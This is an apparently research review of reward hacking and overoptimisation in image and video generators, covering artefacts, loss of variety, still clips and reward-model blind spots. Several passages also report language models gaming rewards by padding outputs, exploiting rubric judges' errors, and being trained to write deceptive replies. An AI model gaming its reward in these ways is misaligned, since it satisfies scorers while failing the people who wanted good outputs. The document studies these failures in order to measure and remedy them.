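Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, did follow an image generator during training. They used Janus-Pro, which predicts image tokens, in versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They tuned it separately with four rewards:

- HPS, a score trained on human preferences
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
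- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, and eight automatic metrics scored the images. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score but lowered the scores for matching the prompt. The metrics in this run began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or ORM raised that reward's own score but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA's rating of image quality. The combined reward gave steadier, moderate gains. PickScore and two other broad metrics did not improve consistently under any of the four rewards.

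These falling metrics are only indirect evidence of worse images, because they are reward models or similar scorers with their own biases. A lower HPS score, for example, could partly reflect less vivid colours.

The images give more direct evidence. HPS led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and adding the detector didn't fix this. The detector and ORM led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, presumably because this makes the objects easier to recognise. Hong and colleagues found artefacts under all four rewards, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. Janus-Pro has no denoising process, so these failures can occur without diffusion.

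Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to test whether reward models detect artefacts. The two images in each pair were for the same prompt, and one had an artefact. A tie counted as half right.

| Scorer | Preferred the clean image | Tie | Preferred the artefact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
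| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA, an image-quality score | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The low accuracies have two different causes. The detector and ORM mostly missed the artefact and gave both images the same score. When their scores differed, the undamaged image scored higher about three quarters of the time. The aesthetic score and MANIQA rated the damaged image higher more often than chance would explain, perhaps because those images were more colourful or detailed. Training a generator on scores that favour damaged images encourages it to produce the damage, whereas scores that miss the damage only fail to discourage it.

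Hong and colleagues introduced ArtifactReward, which prompts a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to say whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the question, using about 200 labelled images to find the wording that best separated clean images from damaged ones. The 80% accuracy may be an overestimate if those images overlap with the test pairs.

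Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards. This table gives GPT-4o's ratings of how realistic the resulting images looked, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training reward | 1B model, without and with ArtifactReward | 7B model, without and with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 and 0.58 | 0.47 and 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 and 0.56 | 0.52 and 0.63 |
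| ORM | 0.48 and 0.56 | 0.58 and 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 and 0.58 | 0.57 and 0.65 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in all eight cases and usually improved the match with the prompt. The aesthetic rating fell wherever HPS was part of the reward, perhaps because ArtifactReward discouraged oversaturated colours.

In the first row, however, all four rewards made the smaller model's images more realistic even without ArtifactReward, which complicates the account of reward hacking. The artefacts in those images may have come from the original generator rather than from tuning.

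The larger model trained on HPS is a clearer case of overoptimisation. Its aesthetic rating rose from 0.55 to 0.65, while realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and the match with the prompt slipped from 0.43 to 0.42. These ratings also come from a model, so human judgements would make them more convincing.

### What goes wrong in each medium

Padding is the most familiar symptom of overoptimisation in text. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning experiment that used a proxy designed to reward surface features. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while true reward stayed near zero. The surface features kept growing until outputs reached the length limit. Quality stalled instead of falling, so not every case follows the hump-shaped curve.

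Text generators exploit other features besides length. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, but the model still overoptimised. Smaller models relied on length more heavily than larger ones.

Saturated colour and glossy lighting may play much the same role in images as length does in text. People like a moderate amount of them, a reward model learns that more is better, and the generator produces too much.

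Artefacts in images are more like confident errors in text. In both cases, the reward model can't penalise a flaw it can't detect, whether that is a false statement written fluently or a bent racket. The comparison isn't exact, because text reward models also favour a confident tone regardless of whether the statement is correct. Flattery still has no measured counterpart in image generators.

### Loss of variety

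Tuning can make outputs more alike even when the reward model is perfectly accurate, as the example of vivid and muted colours showed. As the weight on the KL penalty approaches zero, only the highest-scoring output remains.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* points to another cause in training. The KL penalty is computed on outputs that the tuned generator still produces, so once the generator stops making a certain kind of image, the penalty gives no signal to bring that kind back. Both explanations apply equally to language models.

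Image models can lose much of their diversity when overoptimised. The Vendi score, a common measure of diversity, estimates how many clearly different images a set contains. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore lowered the Vendi score from 72.7 to 36.2, and tuning on HPSv2 lowered it to 33.8. Adding a KL penalty to the PickScore run only raised the result to 39.1, although a stronger penalty might have preserved more diversity.

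Bhatnagar found a milder loss of diversity in the generator tuned on GenEval. For a single prompt, 32 images were equivalent to 3.1 clearly different ones, down from 4.3 before tuning. That generator was trained with a different reward and a KL penalty, so comparing the two studies doesn't show what caused the difference.

In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) used ReFL to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1. The pictures became more appealing but less varied, with increasingly similar faces and the same spots of light recurring in the background. The images were noticeably more varied when the original generator handled the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, which set the composition and pose.

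The same steps may also carry some of the benefits of tuning. On 33 prompts where reinforcement learning had helped a lot, Bhatnagar used the tuned generator for only the first 8 of 40 steps and kept 89% of the gain. Using the original generator for those steps and the tuned one for the rest kept only 30%. These were different generators and rewards, but the results suggest that leaving the early steps untuned could preserve variety but sacrifice better layouts.

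The language-model evidence Bhatnagar cites comes from problem solving, where reinforcement learning makes a correct answer more likely on the first attempt, but the original model often catches up when both get many attempts. In Bhatnagar's image test, the tuned generator stayed ahead, though its lead shrank from 26.8 points with one attempt to 11.8 with 32.

Whether the loss of diversity matters depends on the task. Someone who wants to solve an equation needs only one correct solution, but someone who asks for four pictures of a castle probably wants four different castles. Someone who asks for four opening lines for a story probably wants variety too.

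### Is reward hacking easier to see in images?

Some overoptimisation is easier to spot in images than in text. An extra limb or a neon-coloured face is obvious at a glance, while a reader may need to do research to discover that a confident claim is false. But padding in text is also easy to spot, and no published study seems to have tested whether people detect reward hacking more reliably in images or in text.

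People comparing images can miss some of the damage from overoptimisation. The pictures that Sorokin and colleagues generated became more attractive as they became more alike, and someone comparing two single images would have seen the improvement but not the repetition. An image can also look flawless but not match its prompt, which someone who saw only the picture would not notice. *Flash-BoN* (2026) gives an example in which ImageReward picked an image containing a banana, contrary to the prompt.

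ImageReward also gave that picture the highest score when used as the evaluation metric. Using the same model to select and evaluate images hides its mistakes, because the selected images are already the ones it overrates.

A second model of the same kind can miss similar errors. In Bhatnagar's study, one vision-language model picked the best of 16 images and another judged the result. The judge accepted 34.7% of the picks that people considered wrong, compared with 18.8% of the wrong images from the generator tuned with reinforcement learning. As a result, its judgments showed no real gap between the two methods.

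The detector-based judge was wrong in the other direction. It accepted 89.7% of the tuned generator's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct best-of-16 picks. It measured a gap of 10.8 points, while people saw a gap of 5.5. This judge worked much like the GenEval reward used in tuning and checked colours the same way. Bhatnagar recommends using a judge that differs from both the reward and the picker, or having people check the selected images.

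## What does video add?

Video reward models miss temporal errors that people notice immediately, such as events happening in the wrong order. This problem is separate from disagreement between raters, which also occurs with video. Tuning a generator on these models' scores can also make it produce clips with very little motion.

### A label for five seconds

A rater has to watch a whole clip before judging it. A face may distort for half a second and then recover, and the rater must decide how much that matters.

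In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) had people compare pairs of five-second clips one second at a time. Both clips in a pair came from partly noised copies of the same real video, so their seconds lined up. In over 60% of the pairs, each clip won at least one second. With a single label for the whole pair, DPO makes the winner's bad seconds more probable along with its good ones.

Length also makes automatic judging harder. OpenAI's o3 matched people's choices on 70.0% of one-second segments but only 53.5% of whole clips, which is close to chance. Judging the same clips second by second and taking a majority vote raised its accuracy to 70.6%.

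### VideoReward: three labels and room for ties

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, built a widely used video reward model called VideoReward. They made 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts with 12 generators, then formed 182,000 pairs, always matching clips from two different generators. Professional annotators chose a winner or declared a tie on three separate questions:

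- Visual quality: sharpness, detail and anything else visible in a still frame
- Motion quality: whether movement is stable, natural and clearly present
- Text alignment: whether the clip matches the prompt

Three annotators judged each pair, and a reviewer settled disagreements.

To learn from ties, Liu and colleagues used an extension of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − log θ)

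P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A) − log θ)

Any probability not assigned to either clip winning goes to a tie. With θ set to 5, two clips with equal scores tie 67% of the time, and each wins 17% of the time. When their scores differ by 3, the higher-scoring clip wins 80% of the time and ties 19% of the time.

The plain Bradley–Terry model gave large score gaps to many pairs that annotators had called ties. Modelling ties raised accuracy on the three-way choice from 52.3% to 60.5% for visual quality and from 59.4% to 64.6% for motion. Accuracy on pairs with a clear winner barely changed. Random scores reached 59.1% three-way accuracy on motion, which implies that annotators called roughly 59% of the test pairs ties on motion.

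VideoReward processes the video first, then two markers that produce the visual and motion scores, and then the prompt. A clip's motion score therefore can't change with the prompt. This keeps the three scores separate, but the motion score can't account for someone having asked for a still scene.

The three qualities can pull against each other. Liu and colleagues steered a generator during denoising with the gradient of a weighted reward, then measured how often VideoReward scored the result above the generator's ordinary output:

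| Weight on visual quality, motion and text alignment | Wins on visual quality | Wins on motion | Wins on text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 and 1 | 60.6% | 46.5% | 70.4% |
| 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 | 66.5% | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| 0.5, 0.5 and 0 | 86.4% | 93.2% | 26.7% |

With no weight on matching the prompt, the clips got higher scores from VideoReward for how they looked and moved, but they matched their prompts much less often. In *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran into the same conflict with four reward models and had to tune the weight given to each.

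### Do people agree about motion?

Raters agree more on some questions about a video than on others. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Human Sense*, examined Video-Bench, a dataset in which four people rated each clip. They called a set of ratings consistent if all four were the same or if one differed by a single point. By that rule, 28.8% of clips had inconsistent ratings for whether the action matched the prompt, and 42.9% for the quality of the motion.

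People therefore seem to agree more about whether a dancer spins than about how good the spin looks. Some of the gap could come from the rating scales, since a scale with fewer points makes identical ratings more likely. These figures can't be compared with the agreement rates for pairs of images, because they describe four ratings of one clip.

Zhai and colleagues treat the inconsistent ratings as noise and replace them with predictions from a model trained on the consistent ones. If some of the disagreement reflects differences in taste, this step removes those differences from the data.

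### Pairs that come with an answer

Ordinary preference pairs can't show whether a reward model perceives motion, because the two clips usually differ in many ways. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing a generated clip with a copy that has a single property damaged. In the simplest case, it cuts the clip into six segments and rearranges them so that none stays in its place. Both versions contain the same frames in a different order, so the original is the better clip and nobody has to label the pair.

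The benchmark has 8,000 pairs, 1,000 for each of eight such changes. People still had to confirm that each type of change was visible, but they didn't have to check every pair. Raters compared 45 pairs of each type and could call a tie. They also saw 64 control pairs with the same clip on both sides, and called all of them ties.

| Change to the original clip | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models | People |
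|---|---|---|---|
| Segments in the wrong order | 60.8% | 60.8% | 100% |
| 8 to 12 frames, each held until the next | 71.6% | 71.6% | 93% |
| New motion between fixed frames | 84.7% | 84.7% | 100% |
| One detail of the prompt changed | 74.1% | 78.9% | 98% |
| 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | 78.5% | 80.5% | 84% |
| Weaker generator, same first frame | 73.6% | 76.3% | 98% |
| Weaker generator | 77.9% | 89.6% | 98% |
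| Weakest generator | 64.9% | 81.6% | 100% |
| Average | 73.3% | – | 96.4% |

VideoReward had the highest average of the nine reward models. On shuffled clips, six of the nine did no better than chance. PickScore, which evaluates frames one at a time and so can't use their order, scored 45.0% on shuffled clips but 89.6% at identifying the weaker generator. Two general vision-language models had the same weakness. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 85.5% at identifying the weaker generator and 58.9% on shuffled clips.

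The comparison with people has some limits. People's perfect score on 45 pairs is compatible with a true rate as low as 92%. Li and colleagues shuffled only the clips with the most motion, where a wrong order is easiest to see. People saw both clips together, while the models scored each one separately. Li and colleagues also counted a model's ties as errors, which penalizes models that use only a few distinct scores. But even without ties, the best result on shuffled clips was 61.0%, and these limits don't come close to explaining the 39-point gap between that result and people's score.

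Differences in taste can't explain the gap either. People picked the expected clip in 347 of 360 pairs, so there was almost no disagreement, and the failure lies in the reward models.

Li and colleagues tested whether the models simply see too few frames. VideoReward, for example, samples two frames per second, or about ten from these clips. They ran each model with between 4 and 48 frames, up to that model's limit. Going from four frames to the maximum raised average accuracy by 4.4 points on held frames but only 1.5 points on shuffled clips. VideoReward gained the most on shuffled clips and still reached only 66.1%, while GPT-4.1 and the other general model got worse. Extra frames make a repeated picture easier to catch, but detecting a wrong order requires relating moments that are far apart.

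The training data seem to matter more. Li and colleagues trained two reward models with VideoReward's architecture on 160,000 pairs made by the same eight changes. The one that started from VideoReward scored 89.5% on shuffled clips from new prompts, and the one that started from the small vision-language model that VideoReward is based on scored 84.9%. A model of this size can therefore learn to use frame order, although the test covered only kinds of damage it had seen in training.

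Constructed pairs also helped show how hard it is for people to separate motion from appearance. When raters judged the visual quality of clips with regenerated motion, they preferred the original in 17 of the 20 pairs where they saw a difference, but they never preferred the original in 17 matching pairs of still frames. Poor motion apparently made the whole clip look worse, so asking raters three separate questions doesn't guarantee that their answers are independent.

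### Recognising the generator instead of the motion

Scores on existing benchmarks were poor predictors of this failure. Across the nine reward models, accuracy on five published benchmarks had rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.37 with accuracy on shuffled clips. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but the two UnifiedReward models led two of the video benchmarks and scored only 53.1% and 48.5% on shuffled clips, excluding ties.

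Some video preference benchmarks compare clips from generators of very different quality. On VideoGen-RewardBench, which Liu and colleagues released with VideoReward, the generator Kling 1.5 wins 80.9% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 wins 16.8%. A scorer that recognises the look of each generator can get most of these pairs right without assessing the quality of either clip.

Li and colleagues measured how well this shortcut works by building a predictor whose only input is which two generators made the clips. It picks whichever generator won more often in the rest of the data.

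| Benchmark | Generator names alone | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| VBench-2.0 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

The nine reward models ranked in the same order on GenAI-Bench as they did on distinguishing the original clip from one made by the weaker generator. The benchmark's ranking therefore reflects how well a model separates strong generators from weak ones, which the model can do from sharpness or texture alone.

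The table doesn't prove that any particular reward model uses the shortcut, because better generators also tend to produce better motion. There is some further evidence that VideoReward uses it. On VBench-2.0, VideoReward overrated both generators that had appeared in its training data and underrated both that hadn't. For example, it gave Sora a win rate of 47.9%, while people gave it 61.9%. But with only four generators, such a pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

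VideoReward could have learned the shortcut, since each of its training pairs contained clips from two different generators. The shortcut is useless for tuning, because all the clips there come from the same generator.

### When tuning makes clips stand still

Video generators overoptimise too. Liu and colleagues report that long training with Flow-DPO, their version of DPO for flow-matching models, made the videos clearly worse even as some scores improved. They limited this by using LoRA instead of training the whole network. They also warn that their reward model, VideoReward, can keep giving high scores after people see a marked drop in quality.

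Preference tuning can improve some qualities of a video while worsening others. In a direct derivation of Flow-DPO, the weight that keeps the generator close to the original model shrinks to zero at the noisiest steps. By VideoReward's own scores, clips from a generator tuned this way beat the original model's 88% of the time on visual quality and 91% on motion, but only 28% on text alignment. With a constant weight, the win rates were 91% on visual quality, 81% on motion and 68% on text alignment.

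Preference learning can reduce movement in generated video, a problem with no equivalent in still images. The problem can start with raters, who tend to choose slower clips because video generators often deform limbs in fast ones. Wu and colleagues compare this with the preference for long replies in text. After they trained a model with ordinary DPO on about 10,000 human choices, its "dynamic degree", a standard score for how much clips move, fell from 83.7 to 72.6 on prompts about people in action and from 84.2 to 80.3 on another set.

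When both clips in each training pair came from the same real video, and so moved in similar ways, the score on the first set fell only to 80.0. Adding labels for each second raised it to 84.7. The training used no separate reward model, so the loss of motion came from the choices and from how the researchers had paired the clips.

Reward models can add a bias that people don't share. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, took edited videos and made versions that repeated every second frame, every fourth frame, or only the first frame. VideoReward's motion score was highest for one of these versions in 98% of cases, even though its annotators had guidelines to mark down still scenes. In a separate test, 25 raters chose the original over the first two versions in 96% and 98% of votes, respectively.

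This looks worse than VideoReward's 71.6% on held frames in IsoVRBench. A likely reason is that keeping only 8 to 12 frames of a clip causes large jumps, while repeating every second frame adds only a slight stutter and removes some flicker. The edited videos came mostly from older models, which may flicker more.

Tuning can exploit such a bias. Li and colleagues tuned a video-editing model on a composite reward that included temporal consistency, meaning how closely each frame resembles the next, so a frozen clip gets a perfect score on that component. Motion fell by 61%, while CLIP's measure of how well the video matched the instruction improved slightly. The same reward raised motion by 19% on a second generator, but that test used only eight source videos. Tuning with the reward model VideoScore instead cut motion by 21% and 42% on the two generators.

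Best-of-N caused no comparable drift, presumably because few of the candidates were nearly still. Motion also stayed close to its original level (1% and 9% above it) with a reward model that receives the differences between successive frames as an extra input. Li and colleagues trained this model to reject both frozen clips and clips with random shaking. When trained without the shaken clips, it could not reliably tell real movement from jitter.

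Other projects have run into the same drift:

- In *Reward-Forcing* (2026), applying ImageReward to random frames lowered the amount of motion by more than 10 points, probably because it judges each frame as a still picture.
- In *CoRe* (2026), where the reward model keeps learning during tuning, dynamic degree fell from 68.1 to 56.9 when the generator had to reach a fixed score. It stayed at 69.4 with an objective based on relative scores.
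- *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a separate reward for movement, added to stop a generator from collapsing into static clips.

Preference learning can avoid this drift and increase motion when the choices concern motion and the reward model captures them. For *GenRM-Flow*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) collected about 85,000 preference pairs in which annotators judged only motion, including whether bodies looked sound and actions were continuous. They then tuned a generator with 1.3 billion parameters on rewards learned from these pairs, and its dynamic degree, a measure of motion, rose from 59.1 to 72.4. Even a reward model in the style of VideoReward, retrained on the same pairs, raised it slightly, to 60.7.

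### A generator trained on constructed pairs

In the IsoVRBench study, Li and colleagues also tested whether a reward model that perceives more leads to better videos. They tuned a copy of a 5-billion-parameter generator on each of three rewards: VideoReward, the new reward model trained only on constructed pairs, and the version initialized from VideoReward. People then compared the resulting videos on 80 new prompts in three rounds of voting.

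| Reward used for tuning | Share of comparisons won | VBench-2.0 score |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | 47.3 |
| VideoReward | 43.3% | 49.0 |
| Constructed pairs only | 55.4% | 49.8 |
| VideoReward, then constructed pairs | 51.2% | 51.5 |

People most often chose the generator tuned with a reward model that had never learned from human choices between videos. In direct comparisons, it beat the generator tuned on VideoReward by a modest margin, winning 56.2% of 240 votes, about two standard errors above an even split. Those votes covered only 80 prompts, with three votes on each.

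The best VBench-2.0 score also depends heavily on one of the benchmark's 18 parts, which tests whether a scene stays consistent from different viewpoints. The generator with the highest total scored 70.0 on that part, and VideoReward's generator scored 33.4. Without that part, VideoReward's generator would be ahead.

The reward model's better perception of frame order did not improve the order of motions in the generator's videos. On the part of VBench-2.0 that tests whether motions happen in the requested order, the untuned generator scored 19.9 and the three tuned ones scored 17.1, 17.7 and 13.8. With 181 videos, these drops could be due to chance, but the scores show no sign of improvement. A generator rarely produces clips with scrambled frames. If none of the eight clips in a training group has that fault, a reward model that can detect it has nothing to penalise.

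Disagreement between raters does matter here, because their votes on the tuned generators matched only 59.4% of the time. That puts the ceiling for predicting a single vote between 59% and 72%. A reward model that scored 65% on these pairs might have little room to improve, whereas one that scores 65% on shuffled clips misses something every rater saw.

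## Which remedies from language models work for images?

For images, the best results so far come from combining a preference reward with checklists of what the prompt asked for. More preference data helps less. KL penalties and early stopping mostly delay the damage from over-optimising the reward, much as they do for text. Penalising a single known fault can create new ones in both images and text, although a lot depends on how the penalty is combined with the reward.

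The most complete test on images is an October 2026 study by Ban and colleagues, who tuned two strong generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, on prompts from visitors to Arena. For each of 1,000 other prompts, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared an image from the tuned generator with one from the original. It judged each pair in both orders, and a split verdict counted as half a win, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The researchers tested each run at five stages of training and reported the best result.

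### More preference data

Text reward models now learn from millions of preference pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes models trained on 26 million pairs, which the developers selected from 40 million. But the benefit of more data depends on what the model judges. *WorldPM* (2025) tested reward models trained on up to about 15 million preferences from public forums. The reward models got steadily better at spotting answers with deceptive features as the data and models grew, but not at predicting subjective preferences. If judging images is mostly a matter of taste, more data might not help image reward models much.

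Ban and colleagues tested this with their image reward model. They saved it at several points while training it on about 5 million Arena votes, then tuned FLUX.2-dev with each saved version. All runs also used the same checklist rewards.

| Votes behind the reward model | Win rate of the tuned generator |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | 64.2% |

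Each win rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The gain from the first step is well outside that margin, but using 56 times as many votes after that step added only 3.5 points. The lead over 50% still grew by much more than the 30% that the text law of Aouad and colleagues would give, though that law describes a gold model's score rather than a win rate.

It is unclear whether the extra votes help, because the result depends on the judge. With the same checklist rewards and Gemini as judge, the win rate was 64.2% when the preference reward came from the Arena reward model and 58.1% when it came from PickScore. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it was 56.1% for the Arena reward model and 61.1% for PickScore, which is much smaller and was trained on far fewer choices.

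More prompts for tuning didn't help much either. Training on 100,000 unfiltered Arena prompts gave a win rate 3.6 points lower than training on 10,000 that Gemini had filtered for clear visual descriptions. Cutting the filtered set to 1,000 prompts lowered the final result with PickScore only from 62.6% to 61.5%.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The preference reward was not safe to optimise alone, even though it was based on 5 million votes. FLUX.2-dev won only 50.7% of comparisons at its best stage, which is no measurable improvement. Its images kept their visual appeal but matched their prompts less and less well. Ideogram 4 won only 26.6% with the same preference reward, although its training also included a reward for correct lettering.

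Picking the best of five stages is a form of early stopping, so stopping earlier would probably not have rescued these runs. Training also included a small KL penalty, which didn't prevent the decline.

A KL penalty on an image generator can act mainly like early stopping, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments on text. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), the penalty slowed the rise in reward, but at similar rewards, images from runs with and without it had similar faults.

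In the Flow-GRPO experiments, by contrast, a penalty preserved image quality at the same GenEval reward. The strength of the penalty may explain part of the conflict. When Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82 without a penalty, but only to 21.84 with one. They say a large penalty blocks learning and a small one doesn't stop reward hacking.

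Newer methods try to apply the penalty more selectively. *GARDO* (2025) describes the ordinary penalty as effective against reward hacking but says it slows training and limits exploration. It adjusts the penalty according to how uncertain the reward is. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) adapts the penalty during training. Adding this adaptive penalty to DiffusionNFT produced fewer blank white backgrounds while keeping the reward high.

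### Several rewards at once

Developers of language models often train several reward models on similar data and average their scores, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that found such ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. The paper's own experiments suggest a reason. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary replies (−0.05), and a strong correlation (−0.70) only for replies from a language model trained to write deceptive ones.

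Image developers more often combine different kinds of scorer, but a mixture can do worse than one scorer alone. Ban and colleagues tried a published DiffusionNFT recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, and adds GenEval and lettering rewards in some stages. The tuned FLUX.2-dev won 29.0% of comparisons, compared with 46.1% after training on PickScore alone. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* reports that DiffusionNFT with several rewards raised all five automatic scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The two studies used different generators, but agreement among such scorers is weak evidence of better images.

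One scorer can also dominate when several are added together. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* describes tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on an equal mix of CLIP, HPS and two newer preference scorers, ICT and HP. The HPS score rose for 83% of images, but each of the other three rose for only 47% to 52%. All four scores rose for 12.7% of images.

The paper blames a common target for all prompts, because some prompts allow higher scores than others. It writes the usual loss as

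loss = C − (weighted sum of rewards)

where C is a constant. The value of C can't itself cause reward hacking, since it disappears when one takes the gradient. A more convincing explanation is that this loss has no stopping point, so training keeps raising scores even where only a scorer's mistakes allow further gains.

The proposed method sets separate targets for each prompt by generating 50 images and keeping those that no other image beats. One image beats another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Training then moves the scores of the weaker images towards those of the kept images. GPT-4o also inspects the images at intervals, and if it finds early signs of damage, training drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. By the end, training had dropped every reward except ICT and HP.

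People preferred the resulting images to those from a weighted sum of all four scorers in 80% of comparisons, but to those from HP alone in only 61%. Every reported percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 93, which suggests about 93 comparisons per opponent and a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing good scorers. ICT and HP predicted human choices with about 88% accuracy, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP, although part of that test set came from the team's own earlier work.

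### Checklists and learned rubrics

Rubric rewards came to images from language models, where they can also be hacked. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked language models trained on medical and scientific rubrics. The rubric score kept rising, but a stronger judge's score peaked and then fell by 22 points in the scientific test. If the judge used in training had only been too generous by a fixed amount, the stronger judge's score would not have fallen like this. The paper's remedy is to vary the rubric reward during training.

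*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the training judge's answers with those of three leading models. It found that language models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the judge's errors. The comparison counted a criterion as met only if all three leading models agreed that it was, which by itself lowers the reference score. The judge and the three models also used the same rubrics, so the comparison couldn't detect anything the rubrics left out.

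Ban and colleagues ran into that problem with images. Each prompt has a checklist of about 18 questions, and their faithfulness reward is the share that an image passes. When trained on this reward alone, FLUX.2-dev lost detail and won 36.6% of comparisons.

Adding the preference reward helped a lot, but the generator now sometimes added extra objects, perhaps because they made the requested ones easier to recognise. For example, one prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

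A constraint reward counters this with questions about what should be absent from the image. When Ban and colleagues applied it to every prompt, it removed unwanted objects but also turned one background plain white. They therefore used it only for prompts that Gemini had classed as strict, about 31% of the training set. In 89.5% of cases, two of the researchers agreed with Gemini on whether a prompt was strict.

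These are the win rates on FLUX.2-dev, with the source of the preference reward in brackets:

| Rewards used | Gemini (Arena) | Gemini (PickScore) | GPT-5.4 (Arena) | GPT-5.4 (PickScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| Also constraints, on every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 49.9% |
| Also constraints, on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |

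Adding the faithfulness reward raised the win rate in every column. Gating the reward so that it applied only to strict prompts always did better than applying it to every prompt, by half a point to 11 points. On Ideogram 4 with the Arena reward model, the gated reward turned a worse generator into a better one, raising the win rate from 40.1% without the reward to 55.3%.

These checklists are specific to each prompt. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, instead learned one set of general rules from 256 preference pairs. Gemini 3 Flash looked at each pair, explained why people had preferred the winner, and turned the explanation into reusable rules. A vision-language model then gave each image a probability p of satisfying each rule, and the reward is a weighted sum:

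reward = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_N p_N

Kao and colleagues fitted the rules' weights to the human choices with a Bradley–Terry-style loss and a penalty that pushes the weights of redundant rules to zero. They kept only positive weights, so that satisfying a rule never lowers the reward. They then used Gemini again to generate new rules from the pairs that the existing rules still ranked wrongly.

With these rules, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 62.5% on the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2. It had scored only 26.5% when rating images one at a time without rules, mostly because it often gave both images in a pair the same rating. If ties count as half right, the earlier score is 58.0%, and the gain is about 4.5 points. The rules improved the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, by less than a point when it compared two images directly.

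The rules were more useful as a training reward. Kao and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and tested it on two benchmarks of how well images follow short and long prompts. They also adapted AutoRule, a rubric method developed for text. Both rubric methods in this table learned from HPSv3's preference data:

| Training reward | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
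|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

AutoRule delivered most of the improvement over HPSv3 on three of the four tests, which is good evidence that rubric methods carry over from text. But these tests measure prompt-following, where rubrics should do well. In a separate test, 30 people picked AutoRubric-T2I's image as the best of four 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The reported margin of error of 4 points assumes that all 600 votes are independent, but they covered only 20 prompts, so the true uncertainty is larger.

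The method relies on more human data than the 256 pairs. Kao and colleagues used an existing reward model to help choose those pairs, and Gemini already encoded information about what people like.

### Robust reward models and reference images

Developers can also train a reward model on examples of its own mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues did this for text by training a language model to attack a reward model. The attacker looked for replies that the target scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly:

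attack reward = r₁ − λ × r₂, as long as r₁ is above a threshold for the prompt

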